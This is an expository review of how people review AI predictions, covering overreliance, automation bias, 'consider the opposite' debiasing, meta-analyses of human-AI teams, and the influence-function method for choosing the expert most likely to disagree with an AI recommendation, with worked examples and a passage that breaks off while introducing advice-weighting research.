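# Second opinions and contrary evidence for people who review AI predictions

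## Human review of AI predictions and the reasons to show contrary evidence

Many organisations let an AI system assess a case and leave the final decision to a person. The system proposes an answer, called the AI recommendation, and a reviewer accepts, amends or overrules it. Human review adds safety only if the reviewer catches a fair share of the system's mistakes without rejecting its correct answers, and many experiments suggest that people find this hard. One response, which researchers have tested mostly since 2022, is to give the reviewer contrary evidence, meaning an opinion, fact, explanation or argument against the AI recommendation. A second opinion, meaning a further judgement on the same case from another person or model, is contrary evidence whenever it disagrees with the AI recommendation.

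To grade a tumour, for example, a pathologist counts dividing cells (mitotic figures) on a digital image of the tissue. Software can mark the cells it classifies as dividing, and the pathologist then keeps or deletes each mark and signs the result. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), a study of bias in AI-assisted pathology, cites an experiment in which researchers planted false marks among the software's suggestions and the experts kept a significant number of them.

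Besides missing errors, reviewers can also reject correct predictions. A pathologist who deleted every mark would remove all the false ones, but would also remove the correct ones and make the count wrong.

### Overreliance, underreliance and discrimination

Overreliance means following the AI recommendation when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Discrimination is the reviewer's ability to follow right recommendations and reject wrong ones, which is different from following more or fewer of both. The invented figures below show how these measures can diverge. Four reviewers each see the same 100 yes-or-no cases, and the AI recommendation is right in 80 of them. Because each case has only two possible answers, a reviewer who rejects a wrong recommendation always gives the correct answer.

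| Reviewer | Right recommendations followed | Right recommendations rejected (underreliance) | Wrong recommendations followed (overreliance) | Wrong recommendations rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 72 | 8 | 16 | 4 | 76 |
| Sceptical | 64 | 16 | 8 | 12 | 76 |
| Doubting everything a little more | 64 | 16 | 14 | 6 | 70 |
| Discerning | 72 | 8 | 8 | 12 | 84 |

The trusting reviewer and the sceptical reviewer both decide 76 cases correctly. An experiment that reported only accuracy would show no difference between them, although the sceptic makes half as many overreliance errors and twice as many underreliance errors. The better reviewer for a hospital depends on how much each kind of error harms its patients.

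A simple measure of discrimination is the share of right recommendations that a reviewer follows minus the share of wrong ones. The gap is 10 percentage points for the trusting reviewer (90% minus 80%) and 40 for the sceptic (80% minus 40%). The reviewer who doubts everything a little more follows 80% of the right recommendations and 70% of the wrong ones. That gap is still 10 points, so this reviewer is no better than the trusting one at telling good advice from bad, and makes six fewer correct decisions. When a system is right four times in five, each ten-point fall in trust across all recommendations loses eight right answers per 100 and corrects only two wrong ones. This uniform loss of trust is the main danger for any design that shows people reasons to doubt. Only the discerning reviewer does better than somebody who follows all 100 recommendations without looking and so gets 80 right.

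Much of the research has measured trust or agreement with the AI rather than discrimination. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that trust questionnaires measure an attitude, while agreement rates measure behaviour without accounting for whether the AI was right. They use "appropriate reliance" for roughly what discrimination means here. From 729 search results, they kept 22 papers that measured it with objective metrics. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so it is risky to apply the results to pathologists. The interventions had mixed effects on appropriate reliance, with seven studies counted as positive, five as negative and six as having no explicit effect.

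The order of events in an experiment also matters. In a concurrent protocol, the participant sees the case and the AI recommendation together. In a sequential protocol, which 20 of the 22 papers used, the participant answers first, then sees the recommendation and may change the answer. The researcher can then tell who followed the AI and who would have given the same answer anyway. But answering first is a mild form of cognitive forcing (making reviewers think before they can accept a recommendation), so it may change how people treat the advice. Much software shows its suggestion straight away, and results from sequential protocols may not apply to it.

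### Automation bias and confirmation bias

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines automation bias as the tendency to rely too heavily on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. It produces errors of omission, such as when a pathologist overlooks a dividing cell because the software left it unmarked, and errors of commission, such as when a pathologist keeps a mark the software placed wrongly.

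Effort seems to be part of the cause. The safety report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Participants corrected fewer wrong suggestions when corrections took extra work, and those with more favourable views of AI also corrected fewer. Professionals are susceptible too. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) tested trained pathology experts online under four conditions and found that they relied more on the software under time pressure, while professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. Reliance also rose with the experts' confidence in their AI-assisted decisions. If that holds generally, reviewers' confidence is a poor guide to which cases need a second look.

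Confirmation bias is broader and is not specific to machines. *What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment on self-diagnosis with AI, takes its account from the psychologist Raymond Nickerson. He described a largely unintentional tendency to search for evidence, interpret ambiguous evidence, and remember evidence in ways that favour what people already believe.

The effect on reliance depends on what the reviewer already believed. If a clinician's first impression and the AI recommendation are wrong in the same direction, the clinician takes the match as proof. Rosenbacke calls this "false confirmation". *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* cites Rosenbacke's study of medical professionals judging the risk of recurring ear infections. The same habit of looking for agreement can lead to underreliance when the recommendation contradicts the first impression. Nazaretsky and colleagues found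 that teachers were reluctant to accept AI advice that clashed with what they believed about their students.

In practice, automation bias and confirmation bias are hard to separate, because a reviewer who reads the AI recommendation first may adopt it as the belief to confirm. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) add in *Confirmation bias* that people who check a capable system will often assume at the outset that it is right, because they don't expect anyone to pay them to evaluate a poor one. Any later search for evidence then starts from the AI's answer.

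### The "consider the opposite" experiments

Giving people evidence on both sides may not be enough. In one experiment, the psychologist Charles Lord and his colleagues gave supporters and opponents of capital punishment two studies with opposing conclusions. Afterwards, both groups said they held their original views more strongly. *I Am Right, You Are Wrong*, a later paper on the perceived gap between opposing camps, points out that the participants were describing how they thought their attitudes had changed. Researchers who measured the attitudes themselves found that the two sides did not move apart and, if anything, moved slightly closer. The evidence that contrary material backfires is therefore weaker than Lord's famous result suggests, but people's biased reading of the evidence still needed a remedy.

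Lord, Lepper and Preston (1984), in *Considering the opposite*, tested whether considering the opposite possibility corrects people's judgements. One of their two experiments examined how people take in new evidence about social issues, and the other how people test their impressions of somebody's personality. In each, some participants received an explicit instruction to consider the opposite, and others received materials that made the opposite possibility more salient. Axt and To (2024), in *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, describe the instruction as asking participants whether they would have thought as well or as badly of a study had it reached the opposite conclusion. In both experiments, considering the opposite corrected judgements more than an instruction to be as fair and unbiased as possible did.

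The comparison with the plea for fairness suggests that the participants already wanted to be fair and needed something specific to do or look at. The version with altered materials is the direct precursor of the designs in this field, because it did not depend on people remembering to argue against their own views.

Later work has mostly supported the technique. In a literature review, Axt and To report that versions of it reduced hindsight bias, overconfidence about trivia answers, and anchoring, the tendency of an estimate to stay near the first number a person sees. Of these, anchoring most resembles the situation of a reviewer who has already read an AI recommendation. In 2000, Mussweiler, Strack and Pfeiffer asked experts in a real-world setting to list arguments against a value the researchers had supplied, and the value then influenced their estimates less.

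Considering the opposite does not always work. *The power of past performance in multidimensional supplier evaluation and supplier selection*, a 2024 study of people rating suppliers, found that it lowered some inflated ratings by about a third of a standard deviation and left others unchanged. *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, published in January 2026, told participants in a mock police investigation to try to falsify their own beliefs. With 293 participants, the instruction did not make their ratings of an innocent suspect's guilt more accurate. The instruction was brief and came with no specific counter-argument, so the result is stronger evidence against urging people to question their beliefs than against showing them contrary evidence. Axt and To also describe an experiment in which the technique had no effect when people found the alternative implausible. An AI system that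 has to argue against every recommendation will often produce implausible arguments.

How the technique works is unsettled, and the answer matters for reviewers of AI. Axt and To list three accounts. People may split the difference between the two possibilities. They may become less certain and drift toward the middle of the scale. Or they may notice how easily each outcome comes to mind and judge the easier one likelier. The first two would make a reviewer more moderate about right and wrong recommendations alike, like the reviewer in the table who doubts everything a little more. The third could help a reviewer tell right recommendations from wrong ones, provided that it is easier to argue against a recommendation when it is wrong. Recchia and colleagues, who built on the 1984 experiments and showed people arguments for both answers, found better accuracy on the questions the AI had got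 wrong but no overall advantage.

### Confidence scores, explanations and the meta-analyses

Designers first tried two other aids, confidence scores and ordinary explanations. A confidence score is the model's estimate of the probability that its answer is right, and an ordinary explanation gives the grounds for the answer, for instance by highlighting part of an image. Designers hoped that reviewers would slow down when confidence was low and would notice bad grounds. But a score doesn't show what might be wrong, and it gives no warning when the model is confident and mistaken. An ordinary explanation supports the recommended answer whether or not it is right, so it gives a reviewer who is inclined to agree more reason to do so. *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), a paper on anchoring in AI-assisted decisions, cites experiments by Bansal and colleagues in which such explanations tended to make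 overreliance worse.

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a preregistered meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment reported the performance of people alone, the AI alone and the two together. To compare different tasks, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. Across 370 effects, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). In tasks where participants chose among fixed options, as most reviewers do, this second g was −0.27. Neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to how the combination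 compared with the better of the two alone.

The result depended on whether people or the AI did better alone. The combination beat both when people were stronger (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was stronger (g = −0.54). One set of experiments in the sample shows both patterns with the same interface. On fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with AI 69%. On bird photographs, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, people alone 81%, and people with AI 90%. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems in the sample, and Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at the task are also worse at knowing when to trust the AI, which would mean that those who most need contrary evidence are also the least able to judge it.

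Results vary widely around these averages. Participants ranged from doctors to crowdworkers, and the factors that Vaccaro and colleagues tested, which did not include contrary evidence, explain only some of the variation.

The systems in that sample were also mostly older than today's generative models. *AutoAnalysis*, an update by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone dated 26 October 2026, covers only generative AI, with 1,955 effects from 420 papers, and the pattern is much the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 effects, because few experiments tested the AI by itself. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and people audited only 30 papers at each stage, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

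In the update, AI explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone. When the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, anything that persuades them to follow it more often will raise their scores above what they would get alone, so these gains don't necessarily show that explanations help reviewers tell correct predictions from incorrect ones.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) gives a different reason to think the 2024 result is too gloomy. Of the 74 papers behind that result, only ten included conditions in which participants learned the correct answer after each case. When participants got explanations but no such feedback, human–AI combinations did clearly worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (g = −0.31). When they got both, the estimate was positive (g = 0.3),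 but it came from only 24 effects and its interval ran from −0.18 to 0.48. None of the studies varied feedback deliberately, so the comparison is correlational, but it suggests that reviewers can learn which explanations to believe if they find out how their cases turned out. The case for showing contrary evidence is strongest where reviewers get the answer months later or never, because they have to judge each recommendation on what is in front of them.

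### Where contrary evidence comes from

Contrary evidence can come from another expert, and a system can search for the person most likely to disagree, for example by calculating whose training labels shift the model's prediction toward a different answer. It can also come from another model that predicts a different answer for the same case and gives reasons. Alternatively, a system can list the findings in the case for and against each possible answer and let the reviewer weigh them, or a language model can write an argument for the answer that the AI recommended against.

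## Choosing the expert most likely to disagree with the AI

A doctor who doubts a reading and knows the department well can ask the colleague most likely to see the case differently. In *Doubting AI Predictions*, De-Arteaga, Chouldechova and Dubrawski (2022) proposed that software choose that colleague when the reading comes from an AI system.

The method applies to systems that learn from expert judgements. Each past judgement is a training label, and the organisation usually has a record of who gave it. Training merges the labels into one prediction per case, so a reviewer who reads "positive" can't tell whether the experts would have agreed. The system can recover some of that information from the recorded names. For a new case, it estimates which expert would have answered differently and suggests that the reviewer ask that person.

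The choice of expert matters because a randomly chosen colleague will often agree with the AI. If five of six physicians would agree with the AI about an image, a reviewer who picks one at random will choose the dissenter one time in six. Even if the six are evenly split, the reviewer will choose a dissenter only half the time.

### A separate model for each expert

The simpler variant trains one model per expert. A designer takes only the labels that expert h gave and fits a model to them, so that f_h(x) estimates the probability that h would call case x positive. The main model, which learns from everybody's labels, still supplies the AI recommendation. The system then looks for the expert whose own model points furthest the other way:

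Recommendation positive: ask the expert h with the smallest f_h(x).

Recommendation negative: ask the expert h with the largest f_h(x).

If the smallest of these values is 0.3, the system predicts that the expert would answer "negative" seven times in ten on cases like this one. If the smallest is 0.8, probably nobody would disagree, and the system doesn't need to interrupt the reviewer.

This method is weak because each expert's model learns from only part of the data. An expert who labelled five images and rejected all five gets a model that predicts rejection for every image. A rule that selects the most extreme prediction will therefore tend to select the experts with the fewest labels, whose models are the least reliable.

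### One model and a small change of weight

The influence variant trains a single model on all the experts' labels and estimates how its prediction for the new case would change if one expert's labels had slightly more weight.

Training chooses the parameters θ̂ that make the total loss as small as possible, where the loss L_i measures how badly the prediction for training case i fits its label. Now multiply every loss on expert h's labels by 1 + ε, where ε is a tiny number, and train again:

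θ̂(ε) = the θ that minimises Σ L_i(θ) + ε Σ_h L_i(θ)

Here Σ runs over all labels and Σ_h only over the labels from expert h. With ε = 0.01, each of h's labels counts as 1.01 labels. The influence of h on case x is the rate at which the predicted probability P(x) changes as ε grows from zero:

I_h(x) = dP(x)/dε, taken at ε = 0

An expert's influence is positive if giving that expert more weight would raise the predicted probability of "positive", and negative if it would lower it. The system selects the expert with the most negative influence when the AI recommendation is positive, and the one with the most positive influence when the recommendation is negative.

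Nobody has to retrain the model for each expert, because the fitted model already contains what the calculation needs. At θ̂, the gradients of all the losses add up to zero. Extra weight on h's labels adds ε Σ_h ∇L_i to that total, so the parameters have to move until the gradients cancel again. How far they move depends on the curvature of the total loss, which the Hessian H (its matrix of second derivatives) describes. To a first approximation the parameters shift by −ε H⁻¹ Σ_h ∇L_i, and the chain rule turns this into a change in the prediction:

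I_h(x) = −∇P(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_h ∇L_i

*Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support* (De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues, 2021) gives the full derivation, which adapts a known formula for the influence of a single training example. The loss has to be twice differentiable, so the method can't be applied directly to decision trees. H also has to be invertible, and it may not be if features are strongly correlated.

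Logistic regression makes each part concrete. The prediction is P(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−θᵀx)). Write p_i for the model's prediction on training case i and d_i for the expert's label, 1 for positive and 0 for negative. Then ∇L_i = (p_i − d_i)x_i, H = Σ p_i(1 − p_i)x_i x_iᵀ, and ∇P(x) = P(x)(1 − P(x))x. Substituting these gives:

I_h(x) = P(x)(1 − P(x)) · xᵀ H⁻¹ Σ_h (d_i − p_i)x_i

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The differences d_i − p_i show where this expert answered "positive" more or less often than the pooled model predicted. Multiplying them by H⁻¹ gives a change in the parameters, and multiplying that by xᵀ gives a change for the new case. The factor P(x)(1 − P(x)) is the same for every expert, so it does not affect which expert is chosen.

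### What the formula does with small numbers

A few invented examples show how the method behaves. Neither these examples nor the arithmetic built on them comes from the papers.

The smallest possible model has only an intercept. It ignores the features of the case and always predicts the overall share of positive labels, m. In that model x is 1 for every case, H equals N·m(1 − m), where N is the number of labels, and the formula collapses to:

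I_h = n_h(mean_h − m)/N

Here n_h is the number of labels from expert h and mean_h is the share of them that are positive.

Suppose experts A, B and C each gave 10 labels, with 8, 6 and 4 positives. The overall share of positives is 18/30 = 0.6, so the AI recommendation is positive. A's influence is 10(0.8 − 0.6)/30 = +0.067, B's is 0 and C's is −0.067. The system names C, who gave the fewest positive labels. Each influence is the slope of the overall share with respect to the weight on that expert's labels. As a check, giving C's labels 10% more weight produces 18.4 positives in 31 weighted labels, or 0.5935. The share falls by 0.0065, close to the 0.0067 calculated from the slope.

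The choice is less obvious when experts have labelled different numbers of cases. In the next example, 61 of the 100 labels are positive, so the model predicts 0.61 and the recommendation is again positive.

| Expert | Labels | Positive labels | Share positive | Influence | Influence per label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30 | 27 | 90% | +0.087 | +0.0029 |
| B | 10 | 4 | 40% | −0.021 | −0.0021 |
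| C | 60 | 30 | 50% | −0.066 | −0.0011 |

The method picks C, although B says "positive" less often. C's labels differ less from the average than B's do, but C has six times as many, and the formula multiplies the gap by the number of labels. Separate models would have picked B, and dividing each influence by the expert's number of labels would also have led to B. The 2022 formula doesn't include this division, but De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues use it in the revised text of their paper.

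The number of labels should count for something, because ten labels are weak evidence about an expert. B's 40% has a standard error of about 15 percentage points, while C's 50% has one of about 6. Measured in standard errors, C's gap from the overall share is slightly larger than B's. But influence grows in proportion to the number of labels, while certainty grows only with the square root. An expert with 600 labels and a gap of 2 points would rank above an expert with 20 labels and a gap of 50 points, although the small gap could easily be chance and the large one almost certainly is not. A designer whose experts differ widely in experience should probably use a measure that reflects how certain each estimate is, rather than raw influence or influence per label.

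Real data also show that a source's influence can depend more on volume than on accuracy. Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, studied text about chemicals and diseases that simple rules had labelled automatically. A rule's influence rose with the number of examples it labelled, but not with its accuracy. In another dataset, where crowdworkers had written the examples, volume did not predict influence. The most prolific worker had contributed 35,000 examples and made the model worse overall, which Koh and colleagues confirmed by removing those examples and retraining the model.

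An intercept-only model identifies the same dissenter for every case, but a model with features can identify different dissenters for different cases. Suppose experts A, B and C each label 10 sharp images and 10 blurred ones. A accepts 8 sharp and 4 blurred, B accepts 6 of each, and C accepts 4 sharp and 8 blurred. Each expert accepts 12 of the 20 images, so the intercept-only model gives all three an influence of zero. A model with a separate level for each kind of image predicts 0.6 for both kinds, and it identifies C as the dissenter on sharp images and A as the dissenter on blurred ones, each with an influence of −0.067. The labels are the same in both analyses, but the intercept-only model can't detect how the experts differ because it has no feature for sharpness.

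### Why somebody nearly always pulls the other way

The formula has a property that a designer could easily miss. In an unregularised fit, meaning one without a penalty on large parameters, the gradients of all the losses sum to zero at θ̂. Each label belongs to exactly one expert, so adding up the influences of all the experts adds up all the gradients:

Σ I_h(x), over all experts = −∇P(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ Σ ∇L_i = 0

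In every case, at least one expert therefore has a positive influence and another a negative one, however well the experts agree, unless all the influences are exactly zero. Suppose the three experts again give 10 labels each, of which 10, 9 and 8 are positive. Their influences are +0.033, 0 and −0.033. The third expert's influence is against the positive recommendation, but that expert has said "positive" four times out of five and would very likely do so again.

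If training penalizes large parameters, the experts' effects on a prediction no longer have to cancel exactly. Giving more weight to any expert's labels also weakens the penalty relative to the data, which usually pushes the prediction further in the direction it already leaned. All the experts can then push the prediction in the same direction, but only if they differ very little or the penalty is strong.

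The sign of the influence therefore can't show that an expert disagrees, so the system needs a cut-off for the influence's size, below which it names nobody. In a model with features, the factor P(x)(1 − P(x)) is 0.24 for a prediction of 0.6 and 0.0475 for a prediction of 0.95, so other things being equal, influences are about five times smaller on the confident prediction. With a single cut-off, the cases where the system names nobody would mostly be confident predictions, including confident mistakes. Dividing the influence by this factor removes the problem. The designer could then set the cut-off by checking, on past cases that several experts had judged, how large the influence has to be before the named expert usually disagrees.

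### The earlier use of expert influence

De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues had used expert influence for nearly the opposite purpose, to find cases on which experts would agree. Their data came from a child-maltreatment hotline, where call workers decide which reports should be investigated. Existing models predicted whether a child would end up in a foster home. That outcome misses at-risk children who can be protected by other help, so the researchers wanted a model that also learned from the workers' decisions where the workers were consistent.

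Only one worker had judged each call, so the researchers could not measure agreement in the usual way. Instead, they trained a model to predict the workers' decisions and kept the cases where it predicted one decision with high probability. But a confident prediction could still reflect one person's habits. Workers on night shifts may take different calls from their colleagues, so the model may have learned about some kinds of call from very few people. To remove those cases, the researchers examined how much each worker's decisions influenced a prediction. They checked whether most of the influence came from a few workers, what share of it supported the predicted decision, and whether even the largest influence was negligible. The resulting model was significantly more precise on the cases whose risk the foster-care outcome had missed.

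The balance derived above limits the check based on the share of influence that points in the predicted direction. When the fit is unregularised and every expert has labelled the same number of cases, that share is always exactly half, so it carries no information. It is informative only when the fit includes a penalty or the experts have labelled different numbers of cases. The check for negligible influence doesn't have this problem, and it suits second opinions well because it directly tests whether anybody's labels would move the prediction.

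The earlier paper also contains a warning about the later method. If a well-calibrated model of any kind gives a decision a 95% probability in a set of cases, then people made that decision in about 95% of them. But when a model can't predict the experts' decisions, the experts may be inconsistent, or the model may have the wrong form. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues therefore chose not to infer disagreement from such cases. *Doubting AI Predictions* does infer it, so unlike the earlier work, its results depend on the form of the model, as with the sharp and blurred images.

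The way cases are assigned to experts can also bias the method. Suppose one physician gets all the difficult referrals and the records don't capture what makes them difficult. Her labels will differ from the pooled predictions because her cases are different, and the system will suggest her as a dissenter on cases where she would agree with the other physicians.

### The test on colposcopy images

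*Doubting AI Predictions* tested both variants on 98 cases from colposcopy, an examination of the cervix with a magnifying instrument. Six physicians rated the image quality, not the diagnosis, in every case, which gave 588 assessments. In 66% of cases, they did not all agree. Because all six had rated every case, the researchers could check whether the physician the method named had disagreed with the AI.

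| Cases scored | Influence method found a dissenter | Separate models found a dissenter |
|---|---|---|
| All | 72% | 64% |
| AI prediction positive | 73% | 69% |
| AI prediction negative | 69% | 50% |

The influence method also spread its requests more evenly over the six physicians.

The pooled model's advantage probably comes partly from having more data, since it could learn from all six physicians' labels, while a model for one physician had at most 98. The extra labels would help most with negative predictions, which were less common. The overall figures imply that only about a quarter of the scored cases had one.

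However, the test included no more than 98 cases, so the overall difference of eight points amounts to at most eight cases. The larger gap of 19 points on negative predictions rests on about five cases. The test makes it plausible that influence works at least as well as separate models on data of this kind, but it can't show how much better it is.

It also avoided the method's main difficulty, because every physician had labelled the same cases. No expert could dominate by labelling more cases than the others, and none had a harder set. Most organisations have records like the hotline's, with one judgement per case and unequal workloads. As of late 2026, no later study seems to have tested the method on such records or on any other data.

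### Whether the dissenter is right

The test measured whether the named physician disagreed, but not whether that physician was right. No reviewer used the method to make decisions, so nobody knows whether it would improve or worsen them.

If the AI is right in 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases, as in the earlier table of four reviewers, and the method finds a dissenter equally often on right and wrong recommendations, four out of five dissenters will argue for the wrong answer. The real ratio may be better, because models probably make more mistakes on cases that divide the experts. But a model trained on pooled labels will tend to reproduce the majority view, so when five of six physicians agree with the AI, the method sends the reviewer to the one who doesn't. If majorities are usually right, it brings in more wrong opinions than a random choice would.

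The reviewer may also misinterpret the dissent. If a randomly chosen colleague disagrees with the AI, that is some evidence that the AI is wrong. If the system chose the colleague because she was likely to disagree, her dissent is weaker evidence, since she would often have disagreed even if the AI were right. Her reasons can still be valuable, and a reviewer should probably pay more attention to them than to the disagreement itself. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) found that second opinions reduced overreliance on the AI but increased underreliance.

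A related method starts from a human answer instead of an AI recommendation. *Counterfactual Inference of Second Opinions* (2022) describes how to predict what one expert would have said about a case from what another expert said about it. The method uses a causal model of how experts reach their predictions, which assumes that they don't talk to each other first. This could suit a reviewer who has already recorded a view, because that view contains information about the case that the AI may lack. The researchers tested the model on only one real dataset, and they too left showing the inferred opinions to doctors or other experts for future work.

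Asking a language model to guess where experts will differ, instead of using statistics, can produce errors in both directions. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), an AI system that tried this on reviews of scientific papers missed real disagreements between two scientists and predicted disagreements where they agreed.

### The fairness argument for varied experts

*Doubting AI Predictions* also gives a fairness reason for consulting varied experts. A single AI recommendation hides most of the experts' different perspectives, which can be unfair to patients as well as to the experts. Suppose one of six physicians has long experience with a group of patients the others rarely see, and applies a different standard to them for good reason. A model trained on all six physicians' judgments will mostly reproduce the standard of the other five. A system that refers the reviewer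 to the sixth physician for those patients makes that physician's knowledge available again.

If the system sent nearly every reviewer to the same physician, it would replace one uniform opinion with another and give that physician much more work. Colleagues might also start to discount someone who seemed to object to everything. The influence method's more even spread of requests in the colposcopy test is therefore an advantage, although an even spread isn't valuable in itself. If only one physician has relevant experience, the system should keep choosing that physician.

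Varied experts help only if their labels differ. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues warn that experts can be consistent because they share a bias. If all six physicians underrate the same patients, the model learns to do so too, and giving any one of them more weight won't reveal the error. The method can recover a minority view only if someone recorded it in the training data.

### Influence estimates for large groups of labels

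For logistic regression, the formula gives the slope exactly, but using the slope to estimate the effect of a large change can be wrong. Leaving an expert out entirely is one such change, and a natural reading of "influence" is what the model would predict if that expert had never taken part.

The estimated effect of removing an expert's labels can differ greatly from the actual effect. In the example with 100 labels, removing C's 60 labels raises the share of positives from 0.61 to 31/40 = 0.775, an increase of 0.165, but C's influence of −0.066 implies an increase of only 0.066. Removing B's 10 labels raises the share by 0.023, close to the implied 0.021. In the intercept-only model, the actual effect is always N/(N − n_h) times the estimate, so the error is small for an expert who supplied few of the labels and large for one who supplied most of them.

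Koh and colleagues measured this in real logistic-regression models. On each of five datasets, they built 1,700 groups of training points, each containing between 0.25% and 25% of the data. They made many of the groups from similar points to make the test harder. They then compared the predicted effect of removing each group with the actual effect after retraining. The estimates were often far too small, but they ranked the groups well, with rank correlations between 0.89 and 0.99, where 1 means an identical order. Choosing an expert depends on the ranking. One of six equal contributors holds about 17% of the labels, which is within the range they tested, but C's share in the example is far outside it.

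They also showed that good rankings are not guaranteed. On data constructed to show this, the influence of a group could have the opposite sign from a more accurate approximation. They did not yet know why real datasets behave so much better than the theory requires.

A Newton step is more accurate because it recalculates the Hessian after removing the group. In the intercept-only example, it accounts for C's absence by replacing 100 with 40 in the denominator, which gives the correct 0.165. It requires a new matrix inversion for each group, but this is trivial for six experts and a small model. *Rescaled Influence Functions* (Rubinstein and Hopkins, 2025) proposes a correction that needs less computation and adjusts each training point separately. For logistic regression, it multiplies the influence of point i by 1/(1 − h_i), where h_i = p_i(1 − p_i) x_iᵀ H⁻¹ x_i measures how strongly that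 point affects its own prediction. In tests on images, text and audio, the correction greatly improved the estimates when the model had about as many parameters as training points, or more.

That correction works better for some panels of experts than for others. In the intercept-only example, h_i is 1/100 for every label, so the corrected figure for C is 0.067, hardly better than 0.066. The error there comes from 60 labels acting together, which correcting each label separately can't capture. Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) later proved, in *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions*, that for an idealised form of logistic regression the Newton step is much more accurate than influence when the model has many more parameters than there are removed points. Their proof covers removals much smaller than the square root of the size of the dataset. For 10,000 labels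 that means far fewer than 100, and a regular contributor would normally have given more.

Yet removal may be the wrong comparison. In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) distinguish between approximating an influence badly and measuring a different kind of influence. They calculated the exact effects of removing and of reweighting training examples in a logistic-regression model of clothing images, and the two rankings still differed. Neither ranking is a failed estimate of the other, because each correctly answers a different question. A reviewer needs the answer to a third question, whether this expert would disagree about this case. Even an exact influence calculation can answer that badly, and the only real check is to compare the choice of experts with what those experts said.

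### Influence estimates in neural networks

The derivation is less reliable for neural networks because it assumes that training has found a true minimum and that the loss curves upward in every direction around it. Both assumptions are usually false for these networks.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining in progressively larger networks. They began with a network for classifying iris flowers that was small enough to calculate the Hessian exactly. The rank correlation between estimated and actual effects was 0.97 when they trained it with weight decay, a penalty on large parameters, and 0.51 when they trained it without. Widening the hidden layers from 8 units to 50 cut the correlation from 0.82 to 0.56, and adding layers also lowered it considerably. The accuracy of the estimates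 also depended heavily on the test case, which is a problem for a method that has to choose an expert for each case. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs much larger than their other datasets, even the results of retraining were noisy, so it was hard to say what a correct estimate would be.

Those results concern single training points, and the errors may partly cancel when the estimates for all of an expert's labels are added up. The reason for the fragility is also disputed. Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) considered the fragility unexplained in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* and re-examined the procedures researchers use to validate the estimates.

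More recent work has given influence functions a better foundation, but the standard estimates are still not dependable. Two training runs on the same data can produce different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the data are random. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) therefore studies how the data affect the whole distribution of possible models, and derives influence functions from that without assuming convexity. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) presents a method that avoids inverting the Hessian, which usually has no inverse in deep networks. The method matches the best classical estimates in models with billions of parameters.

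In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the controlled experiment that comes closest to the problem of picking an expert. They trained small language models with and without all the training sentences that had a certain property, such as a particular grammatical construction or fact, and tested whether influence functions traced the learned behaviour back to those sentences. The sentences with high scores were relevant on average, but they did not always have the property. A system choosing from a panel of physicians could make a similar mistake. One physician's labels might strongly influence the prediction for a new image because her clinic used the same camera, and the system would present this as a difference of opinion.

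A designer who needs a neural network to read images can keep much of the simpler mathematics by freezing the network, using its output as features, and fitting a logistic regression to the experts' labels. Rubinstein and Hopkins ran most of their experiments on rescaled influence this way. But the network often produces 2,048 features per image. A panel that has labelled 98 images would then have far more features than images, so ordinary influence would underestimate effects and the regression would need a strong penalty.

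The designer could also skip the influence-function approximation and refit the model once for each expert, giving that expert's labels a little more weight. Influence functions save a great deal of work when someone wants the effect of each of a million training examples, but six experts require only six extra fits, which take seconds for a logistic regression. For a deep network, each fit takes much more compute, and random variation between runs could easily hide the effect of a small change in weight, so the designer would need several runs per expert to detect a difference.

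## Showing a second opinion beside the AI recommendation

Once a system has found a colleague or another model that disagrees with the AI, the reviewer must decide how much weight to give that opinion. Psychologists have studied this problem for decades with human advisers. In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin ran three experiments in which the first adviser was an AI and the second opinion came from a stranger.

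### How people weigh advice

In the standard experiment, called a judge-advisor system, one person (the judge) answers a question, sees an adviser's answer and then gives a final answer. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, and then showed them another student's estimate for each. He measured how far they moved:

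weight of advice = (final estimate − initial estimate) / (advice − initial estimate)

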